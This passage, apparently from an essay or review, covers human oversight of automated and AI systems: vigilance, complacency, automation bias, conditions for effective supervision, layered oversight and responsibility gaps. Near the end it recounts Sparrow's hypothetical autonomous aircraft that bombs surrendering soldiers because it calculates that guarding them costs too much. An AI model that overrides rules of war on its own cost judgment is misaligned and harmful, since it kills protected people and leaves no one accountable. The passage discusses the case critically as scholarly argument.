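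In 1963 Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory applied the theory and found a stricter criterion, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, describes a long-running attempt to reconcile these conflicting results. One early proposal was that the criterion matters more when there is little to look at, and sensitivity matters more when events come fast. The review also treats as plausible the simpler explanation that people sometimes stop looking. Someone who is daydreaming reports no signals and makes no false alarms, which in the data is hard to distinguish from a stricter criterion combined with a loss of sensitivity.

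We might expect a person who reviews an AI system's outputs one by one to grow reluctant to object before she grows unable to see what is wrong, because she sees events slowly, but this extrapolates a long way from the evidence. In three typical experiments reproduced in the review, signals came about 30 times an hour, and the share people detected still fell from roughly 70–85% to 50–75% within two hours. Few organisations would deploy a program that made 30 mistakes an hour. The laboratory tasks were also much duller than reading a contract or a scan. When people monitored complicated displays with 6 to 36 sources of signals, some experiments found little or no decline over several hours, although people missed many signals throughout.

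### Out of the loop

Mica Endsley, an engineer known for her work on situation awareness, and her colleague Kiris showed in 1995 that a person can be wide awake and still be poorly prepared to take over from a machine. They gave people a car navigation task with an expert system at five levels of automation, from working alone, through advice, consent and veto, to full automation. Then the system failed, and people had to continue without it.

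People who had worked under full automation took longer to decide what to do. They had noticed the basic facts about as well as people who had worked by hand, but they understood less of what those facts meant for the task. These effects were smaller at intermediate levels of automation. Endsley and Kiris attribute the loss of understanding mainly to the switch from active to passive processing, which fits Bainbridge's account of plant operators who had no feel for the process they had to take over.

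People who use AI agents describe something similar. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One would give a coding agent a prompt, do something else, and come back only to inspect what it had built. Another scrolled through YouTube while the agent worked. A third said that copying code back and forth from a chatbot had required some involvement, whereas an agent now iterates by itself. These are recollections from a dozen people, so they don't measure how much understanding anyone lost. But none of the three would be well prepared to finish the work if the agent stopped halfway.

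### Complacency

In the standard experiment on complacency, published in 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people fly a simple simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engines, and they were supposed to catch any malfunction the system missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some people and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were detecting far fewer of its failures than people with the alternating one. When monitoring the engines was the only task, people detected failures very well whatever the system's reliability.

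That last result separates complacency from the vigilance decrement. These people could monitor the automation well, but they shifted their attention to another task when they had one. In their research review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and the psychologist Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that practice alone doesn't overcome it.

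Checking a good machine less often isn't always a mistake, though. The people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time available and how well the AI had done before. One of them knew they were checking too little and called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. We can't call reduced checking complacency without some idea of how much checking the machine needed, and very few workplaces have worked that out.

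Outcomes alone also can't show whether people are paying attention. Campagner and colleagues' classification of decisions associates complacency with cases where the person and the machine are both wrong and nobody corrects the error. But a radiologist who studies a scan carefully and can't see a faint lesion leaves the same record as one who barely glanced at it.

### Automation bias

Automation bias produces errors of commission, when people act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they miss something the machine failed to flag. An observer may not be able to tell an error of omission from complacency, and Parasuraman and Manzey treat automation bias and complacency as overlapping, with attention central to both. Errors of commission are easier to isolate because a researcher can record what someone thought before the machine gave its advice.

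*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured automation bias in pathology, counting how often medical experts dropped a correct judgment to follow wrong advice from an AI system. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with the system's advice, and each estimate was classed as above or below 25%. In 560 assessments with AI, they switched sides to agree with the system only 67 times. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and overturned a correct judgment in 38, so the rate of automation bias was about 7%. The rate must have been higher among the cases where this error was possible, because the 560 also include those in which the system was right or the expert had already been wrong. Time pressure did not change how often the error occurred but seemed to make the resulting errors larger, though there were too few cases for a proper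 statistical test.

A wrong prediction can hurt people's performance more than an accurate one helps it. Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* describes an experiment in which people judged whether patients were heading for a medical emergency. Accurate AI predictions improved their performance by 50–60%. When the algorithm was most wrong, their performance got worse by more than 100%, even though the screen also showed data that didn't support the prediction.

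But people don't follow every machine. Starke and Baber, in *The effect of known decision support reliability on outcome quality*, gave 36 people a fraud-detection task and an aid that highlighted important sources of information. They told some people that the aid was 100% reliable, told others 90% or 80%, and told the rest nothing about its reliability. Only those who believed it was perfect followed it systematically. The wider literature is mixed, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* fairly concludes that automation bias persists with AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, but that its size and persistence seem to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

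After their interviews, Dissanayake and colleagues ran an experiment in which thirty-six people completed Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the checks fail, and sometimes had a defect that the checks didn't reveal. People readily identified the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, some never produced evidence that could have exposed the problem, and some had the evidence but misread it. These misses are hard to attribute to one cause, and inattention explains only some of them, since a person can read the code carefully and still test the wrong thing.

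### The arithmetic of rare errors

Take a reviewer who checks 200 outputs a day, at two minutes each, from a system that errs once in 1,000. The checking fills 6 hours and 40 minutes of her day. She meets one error in five working days on average, so

1,000 outputs × 2 minutes ≈ 33 hours of checking per error met

If she misses half of the errors, it takes about 67 hours to catch one. That is worth a specialist's time if it prevents a death, but not if it only prevents a misspelled name.

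Although she meets one error a week on average, the chance that she meets none in a given week is about 37% (0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times). She doesn't know about the errors she misses, so she notices only one every two weeks or so, and otherwise the machine seems never to fail. People in the vigilance experiments with 30 signals an hour would have met about a thousand signals in the time it takes her to meet one error.

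When errors are rare, a reviewer's doubts also become less reliable. Suppose she notices something odd that is 50 times as likely to appear in a faulty output as in a correct one. If the system errs once in 10 outputs, the odds that this output is faulty are 50 × 1/9, a probability of about 85%. If it errs once in 1,000, the odds are 50 × 1/999, a probability of about 5%. A reviewer who learns from this experience will want stronger evidence before she flags an output. She will usually be right to let these cases go, and it is hard to call that careless, but she will miss more of the errors she is there to catch.

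### Is a nearly perfect machine the hardest to supervise?

The philosopher John Zerilli and his colleagues argued in 2019 that a machine is often dangerous when it is reliable enough for people to trust it but still unreliable enough to need supervision. When a machine errs frequently, people keep an eye on it, and experiments generally find that they detect more of its failures. As it improves, they start to assume that it won't fail, and they detect fewer. Complacency no longer matters once the machine is so good that there is almost nothing to catch.

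Zerilli and his colleagues didn't think anyone could train this tendency away, so they looked for ways around it. In high-stakes settings, they suggested using a machine so obviously imperfect that nobody will rely on it, automating only those parts of a decision that a machine does almost perfectly, or waiting until the whole system is good enough. New Zealand's accident compensation scheme, which receives about two million claims a year and accepts some 96% of them, was preparing to take the second option. Its program could accept simple claims but could not decline any. Claims that were incomplete, hard to classify or complex went to staff. Nobody had to watch the program for wrongful refusals, because it couldn't make them, but it might accept some undeserving claims.

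The argument about attention seems right. The step from attention to danger is weaker, because what reaches the patient or customer is

undetected errors = errors made × share missed

If a system errs once in 1,000 outputs and its reviewer misses half the errors, 0.5 errors per 1,000 get through. If a system errs 50 times in 1,000 and an alert reviewer catches 90% of the errors, 5 get through. The second reviewer does a much better job and has more control over what happens, but a tenth as many errors reach the public with the first system. The second reviewer would have to catch 99% of the errors to match it. This comparison treats all errors as equally bad, and they may not be. Zerilli and his colleagues cite a concern that autopilots now fail only in complex situations that their designers couldn't foresee, so pilots can't train for them.

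They are also imprecise about the threshold at which the danger ends, describing it both as near perfection and as better than a human expert. These can be far apart. One of their examples of software approaching the standard predicted the outcomes of human rights cases with 79% accuracy. Such a program might do better than most lawyers and still get about one case in five wrong, leaving errors for an attentive person to correct if she could tell which predictions were wrong.

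Manzey has since drawn attention to nearly the opposite problem, in a 2025 paper with Rieger, Onnasch and Roesler on why highly reliable decision aids often lead to poor joint performance. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, which cites that paper, argues that overruling a good machine is now a bigger problem than blindly following a bad one. People want to feel that they contribute, especially if they are legally responsible for the decision. They also underestimate the machine's accuracy, even after seeing the figures, and forgive a human adviser's mistakes more readily. Earlier research on alarm systems found that people often trust their own eyes too much, so that person and alarm together detect less than the alarm would alone.

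People trust good machines too much in some cases and too little in others, probably depending on whether they have formed a view of their own. A radiologist who has studied the scan has an opinion to defend, while a reviewer on her 180th output of the day often has none, so she approves it. An organisation can easily have both problems, with staff who approve the routine cases without much thought and overrule the program on the ones that interest them.

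### Which remedies work?

Mackworth found that telling people to concentrate had no effect on the vigilance decrement, and Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias either. Accountability might help. In an experiment from 2000, people held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance showed less automation bias, though Parasuraman and Manzey didn't regard this as conclusive. In a later experiment on choosing job applicants, reminding people of their responsibility didn't change how much they verified, but telling them about the system's errors did.

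A more demanding remedy is to make people judge the case before they see the machine's answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance. It did not eliminate over-reliance in the pathology study, where experts made an initial estimate and still abandoned 38 correct judgments. It may also encourage people to keep a wrong first answer, as many clinicians did in Campagner and colleagues' study. If judging an output from scratch takes ten minutes instead of two, our reviewer needs 167 hours for each error encountered. Zerilli and his colleagues remarked that such a rule comes close to telling people not to use the machine. The rule makes more sense for a small number of grave decisions, or for a random sample of ordinary ones.

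Employers can make errors less rare by planting some. If the reviewer's employer adds four known errors to her 200 daily outputs, about 2% of what she sees is faulty instead of 0.1%, and her work takes eight more minutes a day. Vigilance research gives some reason to expect this to help. People detect a larger share of signals when signals are common, and those who train with frequent signals do better later even when the signals become rare. Planted errors also let the employer measure how many she misses. They provide 20 tests a week, whereas 20 real errors would take 100 working days to appear, and nobody would know about the ones she missed.

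The same research suggests that planted errors may make a reviewer readier to object without making her better at telling good outputs from bad. In a 1969 experiment in which between 2% and 36% of the displays contained a target, people reported more targets when they were common, but they also raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity over the watch stayed the same. Somebody has to deal with the extra objections, invent convincing errors, and make sure each planted error is removed before it reaches a patient's file. An employer can plant only the kinds of error it has thought of, so a good score is weak evidence that a reviewer would catch other kinds. Zerilli and his colleagues considered the method promising but wanted more evidence, and it still seems to need testing with current AI systems.

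Breaks have better support, at least against the vigilance decrement. Mackworth found that a half-hour rest, or even a telephone call, could reduce or remove the decline. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced it, though the interruptions took up roughly a tenth of the watch. Rotating duties should give each person a similar rest without leaving the post empty, although that is an inference from experiments on breaks. Rotation also requires more trained staff, and each handover puts someone in charge who doesn't know what has been going on. It probably does little for complacency, because a rested person can trust the machine just as much as a tired one. Having two people watch together isn't clearly an improvement, because, as Parasuraman and Manzey noted, people who share a monitoring task tend to make less effort than they would alone.

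Alerts that direct attention can save a lot of time. Suppose a second program flags 10% of the outputs and these contain 80% of the errors. The reviewer then spends 200 minutes on every 1,000 outputs and encounters 0.8 errors, or about four hours per error instead of 33. The coding experiment suggests she would also look more carefully, since people spotted defects readily when a check had visibly failed. In-Mind recommends that systems show their confidence as low, medium or high, because people struggle to use percentages.

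The drawback is that the other 20% of errors are among outputs that the program has in effect marked as safe, where people are most likely to make errors of omission. The arrangement also depends on the program identifying doubtful outputs, and the confidence measures that Shi and colleagues tested did this poorly. Setting the alert to flag more outputs would catch more errors but produce more false alarms, and people who get too many false alarms stop responding.

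Monitoring the supervisor's gaze addresses the simplest failure, which is not looking. A camera can detect that a driver's eyes have left the road and trigger a warning within seconds, which training cannot do. Gaze monitoring is less useful for office work. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded their programmers' gaze, pulse, cursor movements and keystrokes, but they caution that such signals are usually ambiguous. Someone who sits still may be reading closely or daydreaming. Monitoring also intrudes on workers' privacy, since it means filming their eyes all day. And it could give their employer false confidence, because a programmer can look straight at the evidence of a defect and misread it.

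## What does a human supervisor need, and how well does supervision work?

Supervising a machine requires knowledge and authority as well as attention. A nurse who constantly watches a patient monitor can't help if she doesn't know which readings are dangerous, or if the hospital won't let her change what the program does. What else a supervisor needs depends on her tasks.

### The supervisor's work

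Thomas Sheridan, who helped devise the ten-level scale of automation, divided the supervision of an automated system into five functions: planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. We can apply them to a program that looks for bleeding in head CT scans, one of the examples in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026). Suppose it sorts the scans in an emergency department and moves those that probably show a bleed to the front of the radiologists' queue. Its supervisor has to:

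1. Plan: decide which patients' scans the program will sort and how long someone with a bleed may wait.
2. Teach: turn the plan into instructions the program can follow, such as how probable a bleed must be before a scan jumps the queue.
3. Monitor: watch the waiting times, and check whether radiologists keep finding bleeds in scans that the program left at the back.
4. Intervene: move a scan by hand, change a setting, or switch the program off and read the scans in the order they arrive.
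5. Learn: record what went wrong, for example that the program overlooks small bleeds in older patients, and use this in the next plan.

Arguments about human control mostly concern monitoring and intervening. But a radiologist on the night shift who can move individual scans still works within a plan and a setting that somebody else chose. If the setting is badly wrong, she may spend the whole night correcting its effects. If the program learned from old scans, even the hospital does little of the training, because the manufacturer chose the data and decided which settings to leave adjustable.

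### Four conditions

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of supervision to be reducing risk. In their view, a supervisor is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

- She has the power to change the system or its effects.
- She knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to know what would reduce it.
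- She has self-control, meaning that she can choose any course of action open to her and follow it through.
- Her intentions fit the role, so she wants to reduce the risk and gives proper weight to the interests of the people affected.

Sterz and colleagues regard power, knowledge and self-control as together sufficient for moral responsibility, so they summarise effective supervision as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. They include intentions because someone can be fully responsible for supervising badly.

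A human supervisor needs the power to intervene as well as observe. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, gives an example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In 2020 the British exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise pupils' grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

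A supervisor's power to override a system can also exist only on paper. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could override the category, but they had too many cases, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher up.

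The kind of change a person can make also matters. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, use the term "trivial monitoring" for a setup in which the person can only stop the system. In their example, a route planner proposes one route, which the driver can take or ignore. She has more influence if it offers several routes, and more still if she can tell it why she is travelling and when she needs to arrive, since it may then suggest the train. Chiodo and colleagues think the most involved arrangement has the greatest potential for safety. They may be right, but the radiologists in the knee study had full power to change the diagnosis and were less accurate than the machine they were overruling.

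A supervisor who lacks the relevant knowledge has to guess or defer to the machine. Judges in the Basque Country use a tool, first developed for the police, that estimates the risk of severe violence by a partner. According to the EDPS, judges and police officers often lacked the training to interpret its scores, and some followed them uncritically. Sterz and colleagues don't require perfect knowledge. The supervisor of a factory robot doesn't need to know how its software works if she can tell that it is about to hit someone and knows where the stop button is.

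Sterz and colleagues still count her as self-controlled if she hits that button by reflex, but not someone whose job overseeing a fleet of driverless vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. That person may have a good screen, working controls and a desire to do well, but is supervising in name only. Treating self-control as a condition of supervision places the problem in the design of the job, which an employer can change.

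A supervisor whose intentions don't fit the role may rubber-stamp the system's outputs or misuse the power to override them. Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who supervises a university admissions program and overrides it when it ranks people of colour highly. Ordinary incentives are probably a more common cause than prejudice. Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax records and issued debt notices when the two didn't match. Staff were supposed to review the notices, but managers set targets for the number issued, and many employees processed them without a proper check.

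An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which the EDPS also describes, found something similar among 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system that wasn't. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

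The four conditions are better for predicting that supervision will fail than that it will work. We can tell without any data that an adviser whose manager has banned overrides won't correct much. But a rested, well-meaning radiologist with good screens and full authority may still miss half of the program's errors. Sterz and colleagues could reply that she didn't know enough, since they require "sufficient" knowledge and deliberately let the amount depend on the context, but then the only way to find out whether she knows enough is to count the errors she catches.

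### When to step in

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal detection theory, as vigilance researchers do, to count a supervisor's successes and failures. They treat an error in the system's output as the signal. Flagging an error is a hit, letting one through is a miss, and flagging a correct output is a false alarm. The supervisor's results depend on her sensitivity and her criterion, which here is her threshold for stepping in.

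The following numbers are invented. The supervisor of the CT program checks 1,000 of its readings, 100 of which are wrong. Whenever she flags a reading, a colleague reads the scan again.

| The supervisor flags a reading | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct readings passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| only on strong evidence | 50 | 50 | 21 | 879 |
| on moderate evidence | 84 | 16 | 143 | 757 |
| on slight evidence | 98 | 2 | 450 | 450 |
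| on moderate evidence, after training that raises her sensitivity | 98 | 2 | 143 | 757 |

Without the training, her sensitivity is the same whatever her threshold. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* gives a formula for calculating it from results like these:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of errors she catches, F is the share of correct readings she flags, and z converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. When she flags on moderate evidence, H is 84% and F is 16%, so d′ = z(H) − z(F) = 1 − (−1) = 2. d′ is also 2 when she flags only on strong evidence or on slight evidence. The training raises it to 3.

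Which threshold is best depends on what the mistakes cost. If a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the total cost, measured in false alarms, is 521 for the strict threshold (50 × 10 + 21), 303 for the moderate one and 470 for the lenient one. If a miss is 50 times as bad, the lenient threshold is best. In general, she should flag a reading when

(probability of this evidence if the reading is wrong) ÷ (probability of it if the reading is right) > (correct readings ÷ wrong readings) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

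If 900 readings are correct, 100 are wrong and a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the right-hand side is 9 × 0.1 = 0.9, so she should flag a reading even if the evidence is slightly more typical of a correct one. If only one reading in 1,000 were wrong, the right-hand side would be about 100, and most of her doubts would be too weak to justify a flag. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* applies the same reasoning to a machine that checks pills. A false alarm there causes a minor disruption, while a miss could give a patient the wrong drug, so a machine that flags readily is better.

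The distinction between sensitivity and threshold helps an organisation choose a remedy. The Polish advisers may have known which categories were wrong, but their managers had in effect raised their threshold, so teaching them to spot errors would have helped little. Sterz and colleagues mention a subtler example, in which people who have to file a report every time they override a system may let an output stand when they have a doubt they can't easily put into words. More time, better information and practice with known errors are more likely to improve sensitivity.

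Langer and colleagues extend the account to unfair outputs, but this requires someone to choose a standard of fairness first. Suppose a program shortlists 30% of the men who apply for a job and 20% of the women. This is an error if fairness means shortlisting equal shares of each group, but if it means treating equally qualified people alike, we can't tell without knowing the applicants' qualifications. Supervisors with different standards will count some of each other's hits as false alarms. A supervisor who sees one application at a time may never notice the difference in rates.

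### The case against relying on supervisors

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 documents, mostly laws and bills, that call for human oversight of algorithms in government. Some restrict fully automated decisions. Others require that officials be free to depart from the algorithm. The most demanding require "meaningful" human involvement, which usually means that the official can overrule the algorithm, understands it and doesn't rely on it too heavily. Green found that the evidence gives little support to any of these approaches.

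A ban on purely automated decisions is easy to get around, because an official who approves everything satisfies it. Letting officials overrule a system doesn't guarantee that they will correct it well. Police officers in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. In the studies Green reviewed, explanations didn't help people use an algorithm's predictions well, and sometimes made them trust wrong predictions more. Adding an explanation to the screen may therefore not satisfy Sterz and colleagues' knowledge condition.

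Green had studied the question directly with the computer scientist Yiling Chen. In their experiments, members of the public predicted outcomes such as whether a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release, some with the help of an algorithm's risk score. The scores made their predictions more accurate. But people judged the algorithm's accuracy poorly, and when they departed from its advice they usually made the prediction worse. They also showed racial bias in how they used the scores. A later experiment found that people who saw a risk score gave risk more weight against other considerations, apparently without realising it. A supervisor influenced in this way could regularly overrule the algorithm and still give risk more weight than they would have without the score.

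Green's second criticism is that requiring a supervisor makes people feel safer about using a bad algorithm. A reviewer of an algorithm that is right 95% of the time ought to agree with it in about 95% of cases, yet some official guidance warns that a decision should count as automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. Green thinks officials who distrust an algorithm enough to want staff to overrule it often should improve it or stop using it.

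In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending. It upheld one man's sentence, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to have a score if it may only support a conclusion the judge would have reached anyway, since it can improve sentences only by changing some of them.

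The EDPS reaches a similar verdict by listing twelve assumptions that it considers false or too optimistic:

- Two concern the technology: that a system will only meet the conditions its designers expected, and that it will hand unusual cases to a person.
- Seven concern people and machines together: that automation doesn't influence human judgment, that a decision isn't automated if a person supervises it, that operators have the authority to decide, that they have the means to override the system, that people and machines do better in combination, that explanations improve oversight, and that oversight makes up for a system's defects.
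- Three concern people: that operators know what to do, that they are able to do it, and that their intentions fit the role.

The assumption about unusual cases fails partly because a system may not detect that a case is unusual. In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck crossing the road against a bright sky, so it couldn't alert its driver, and the crash was fatal. The belief that oversight makes up for defects is closest to Green's worry. The providers of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, relied on doctors to catch its unsuitable suggestions, but many doctors lacked the time and understanding of the program to challenge it.

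The EDPS chose these cases because supervision failed in them, so they show how it can fail but not how often it does. Most of Green's evidence comes from controlled studies, and in many of them members of the public made predictions about strangers. An official who does the job every day may have information and experience that those participants lacked.

### When officials overrule a program

The best field evidence on this point comes from child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone calls to report possible neglect or abuse, a call worker decides whether the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced a program that gives most cases a risk score from 1 to 20, but a technical fault made it show the wrong score in some cases. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and checked whether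 workers had followed the wrong ones.

When the program predicted a very high risk that a child would have to leave home, it labelled an investigation as mandatory, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without one. Workers still declined to investigate 34% of these cases, and 43% of those where the fault had caused the label.

They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. The outcomes suggest that these choices were sound. The county provided services to the family in more than half of the investigated cases whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases.

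De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for this success. The workers had heard the call and could look up the original records, which were correct even when the program had misread them. They had learned to make these decisions before the program existed. The program also displayed no explanation that might have discouraged them from checking. The study can't show which of these mattered, and it doesn't show whether people hired after the program arrived would do as well.

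The results are a limited measure of good judgment, because the recalculated score is only another estimate of risk and nobody visited the families whose cases the workers closed. Workers also still investigated 57% of the cases mistakenly labeled mandatory, though some of those families may have needed a visit anyway. Still, the study is hard to reconcile with the view that people can't correct algorithms, and Green acknowledges it as an exception.

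Judges seem to do worse. Green cites evidence from several parts of the United States that judges frequently overrule recommendations to release a defendant and are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. In Allegheny County, by contrast, introducing the program did not widen the racial gap in investigations. But it is harder to tell whether a judge's override was right, because a jailed defendant cannot show that he would have come to court.

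Randomised trials avoid part of this difficulty. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes the first in a real court, in which a judge saw risk scores and a recommendation in randomly chosen cases and decided the others without them. A later analysis of this trial, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), found that the recommendations didn't improve the judge's decisions about cash bail, and that following them automatically would have produced worse decisions. The second finding is less direct, because the tool never decided a case alone. But if it is correct, this judge was right not to defer to the tool, which can't be said of every judge in Green's review.

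### Supervision in layers

The most developed reply to the critics comes from a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, in the summer of 2025. The framework that Gaube and colleagues drew up there accepts much of the criticism, including the point that a supervisor can create an illusion of control. Its main proposal is to stop expecting one person to do everything. It separates the task (reading CT scans, with the program, its users and the hospital's rules) from the oversight of that task, and then divides the oversight into at least three layers:

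- In real time, a radiologist corrects a wrong report before it affects the patient.
- At the level of the whole system, developers or safety officers look for patterns across many cases and can retrain the program or change how people use it.
- For compliance, an officer checks that the hospital is meeting its legal and contractual obligations and can demand changes.

Some problems are almost impossible for front-line staff to notice. Suppose that after a software update the program misses 4% of bleeds instead of 2%. A radiologist who sees five bleeds a week would see a miss about every five weeks instead of every ten, and could easily put the increase down to chance. A safety officer with records of 100 bleeds a week would find about 40 misses in ten weeks instead of 20.

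Similarly, in the Allegheny study, call workers made up for many of the wrong scores, case by case, apparently without discovering the fault that caused them. Someone could have found it by comparing the program's inputs with the county's records, but that wasn't the call workers' job.

For each layer, Gaube and colleagues ask whether the right information reaches the people doing the oversight, whether they can notice it, whether they interpret it correctly, whether they are able to act, and whether a suitable intervention is available at that moment. A hospital can use these questions to check whether it meets Sterz and colleagues' conditions. For example, a radiologist may have permission to suspend the program, but that intervention isn't really available if it means reading 300 scans unaided before morning.

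They also distinguish three increasingly demanding things a supervisor might do: take over when the system fails, detect its individual errors, or achieve synergy with it. An organisation should decide which of these it expects, because someone trained to take over in a power cut hasn't necessarily learned to spot a faint bleed that the program missed.

The researchers tried out their template for documenting oversight on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two people were formally responsible for oversight and that each might leave it to the other. Adding layers of oversight can make this problem worse, since a radiologist may be less careful if she knows that a safety officer will look at the figures. These exercises only described systems, so they provide no evidence yet that organisations using the framework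 cause less harm. Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible for some systems of many interacting AI agents, which may need limits set in advance instead.

Green would require a government agency to justify an algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that the proposed supervision works and that the algorithm improves officials' decisions. The agency could go ahead only after public review and approval. This requirement complements the layers, which can improve the supervision of a reasonable program but don't give anyone grounds to reject a bad one at the outset. It would also delay useful programs, and good evidence about supervision is hard to collect before a program has been used in practice. A limited trial with a fixed end date seems a sensible way to collect some of that evidence.

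### Running a process and overseeing it

Some people have to supervise a process that they also run. Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone outside the chain that produces a decision, whereas a radiologist whose signature releases each report is part of that chain. They allow that one person can hold both roles but warn that this invites conflicts of interest and automation bias. An overseer should notice if the radiologist has begun to sign reports too quickly, but the radiologist herself is probably the person least likely to notice.

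Sterz and colleagues describe a human resources manager who has to invite the best candidates to interview and also make sure that the program's shortlist is fair. If the only way to correct an unfair shortlist is to invite people who look weaker on paper, the two duties conflict. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment put their company's interests first, which suggests that the manager is likely to favor inviting the best candidates over correcting the shortlist.

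Separating the roles completely would also have drawbacks. People who do the work know what a normal case looks like. The Allegheny call workers corrected wrong scores while making the decisions those scores were meant to inform, and their two roles didn't conflict much because spotting a wrong score also helped them choose the right cases to investigate. The warning applies more strongly when correcting the machine makes a person's main job harder, as it does for the manager with a vacancy to fill.

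Baum and Laux accept that the person running a process is sometimes the only plausible overseer on the spot. They would then place an independent reviewer at another layer and have the system show the operator where her judgments differ from an outside benchmark. They don't think either measure removes the tension. In a large hospital, the radiologist could keep her power to correct the program while a safety officer counts how often she uses it and how often she is right. A clinic with only one radiologist would have to send a sample of its scans to someone elsewhere.

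## Who is responsible when a person and a machine act together?

Suppose a program marks a scan as low risk and sends it to the back of the queue, and as a result a radiologist signs a report that misses a bleed. The radiologist can say that the program misled her. Its maker can say that a doctor was there to check it, and the hospital can say that it bought an approved product and hired a qualified doctor. If all these excuses are valid, there is a responsibility gap, meaning that nobody can fairly be blamed for the harm even though it seems someone should be.

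### Matthias and the learning lift

The term comes from Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We can fairly hold people responsible only for what they control. They must know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely between suitable alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual passes control from the maker to the operator, because it tells her what the machine will do. If someone burns down his house with a candle, we blame him. If the candle explodes, we blame the maker.
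3. A machine that goes on learning while in use changes its own rules. Its maker can no longer predict what it will do, and no manual can tell the operator.
4. People often can't supervise such a machine, because it works too fast or has better information than they do.
5. We can't do without these machines.

We must therefore either blame people for things they couldn't control or accept that nobody is responsible. One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The lift learns by trial and error, so occasional errors are part of its normal operation and not a defect in the usual sense.

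The third premise is the weakest, because being unable to predict a particular error is different from having no control. The lift's maker knows that somebody will get stranded, even if it doesn't know who, and it could have added a rule that no call waits longer than five minutes. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. In another footnote, he sets statistical knowledge aside because a percentage is no guarantee against error. But we often blame people for risks they knew only as percentages. For example, we would blame a bus company for skipping its brake inspections, even though it couldn't know which bus would crash.

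### Sparrow and the surrendering soldiers

In *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow (2007) made a similar argument about weapons. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. The aircraft has the facts right, but it may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow asked who should be tried when an autonomous aircraft does it.

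The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong people. More importantly, a system that learns and chooses for itself will do things they didn't intend or foresee, and blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commanding officer accepts a risk when she deploys the weapon, much as she does when she orders artillery fire that may land off target. But if the weapon chooses its own targets, her orders don't determine what it does. That leaves the machine, and Sparrow thinks we can't punish something that can't suffer. Since a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

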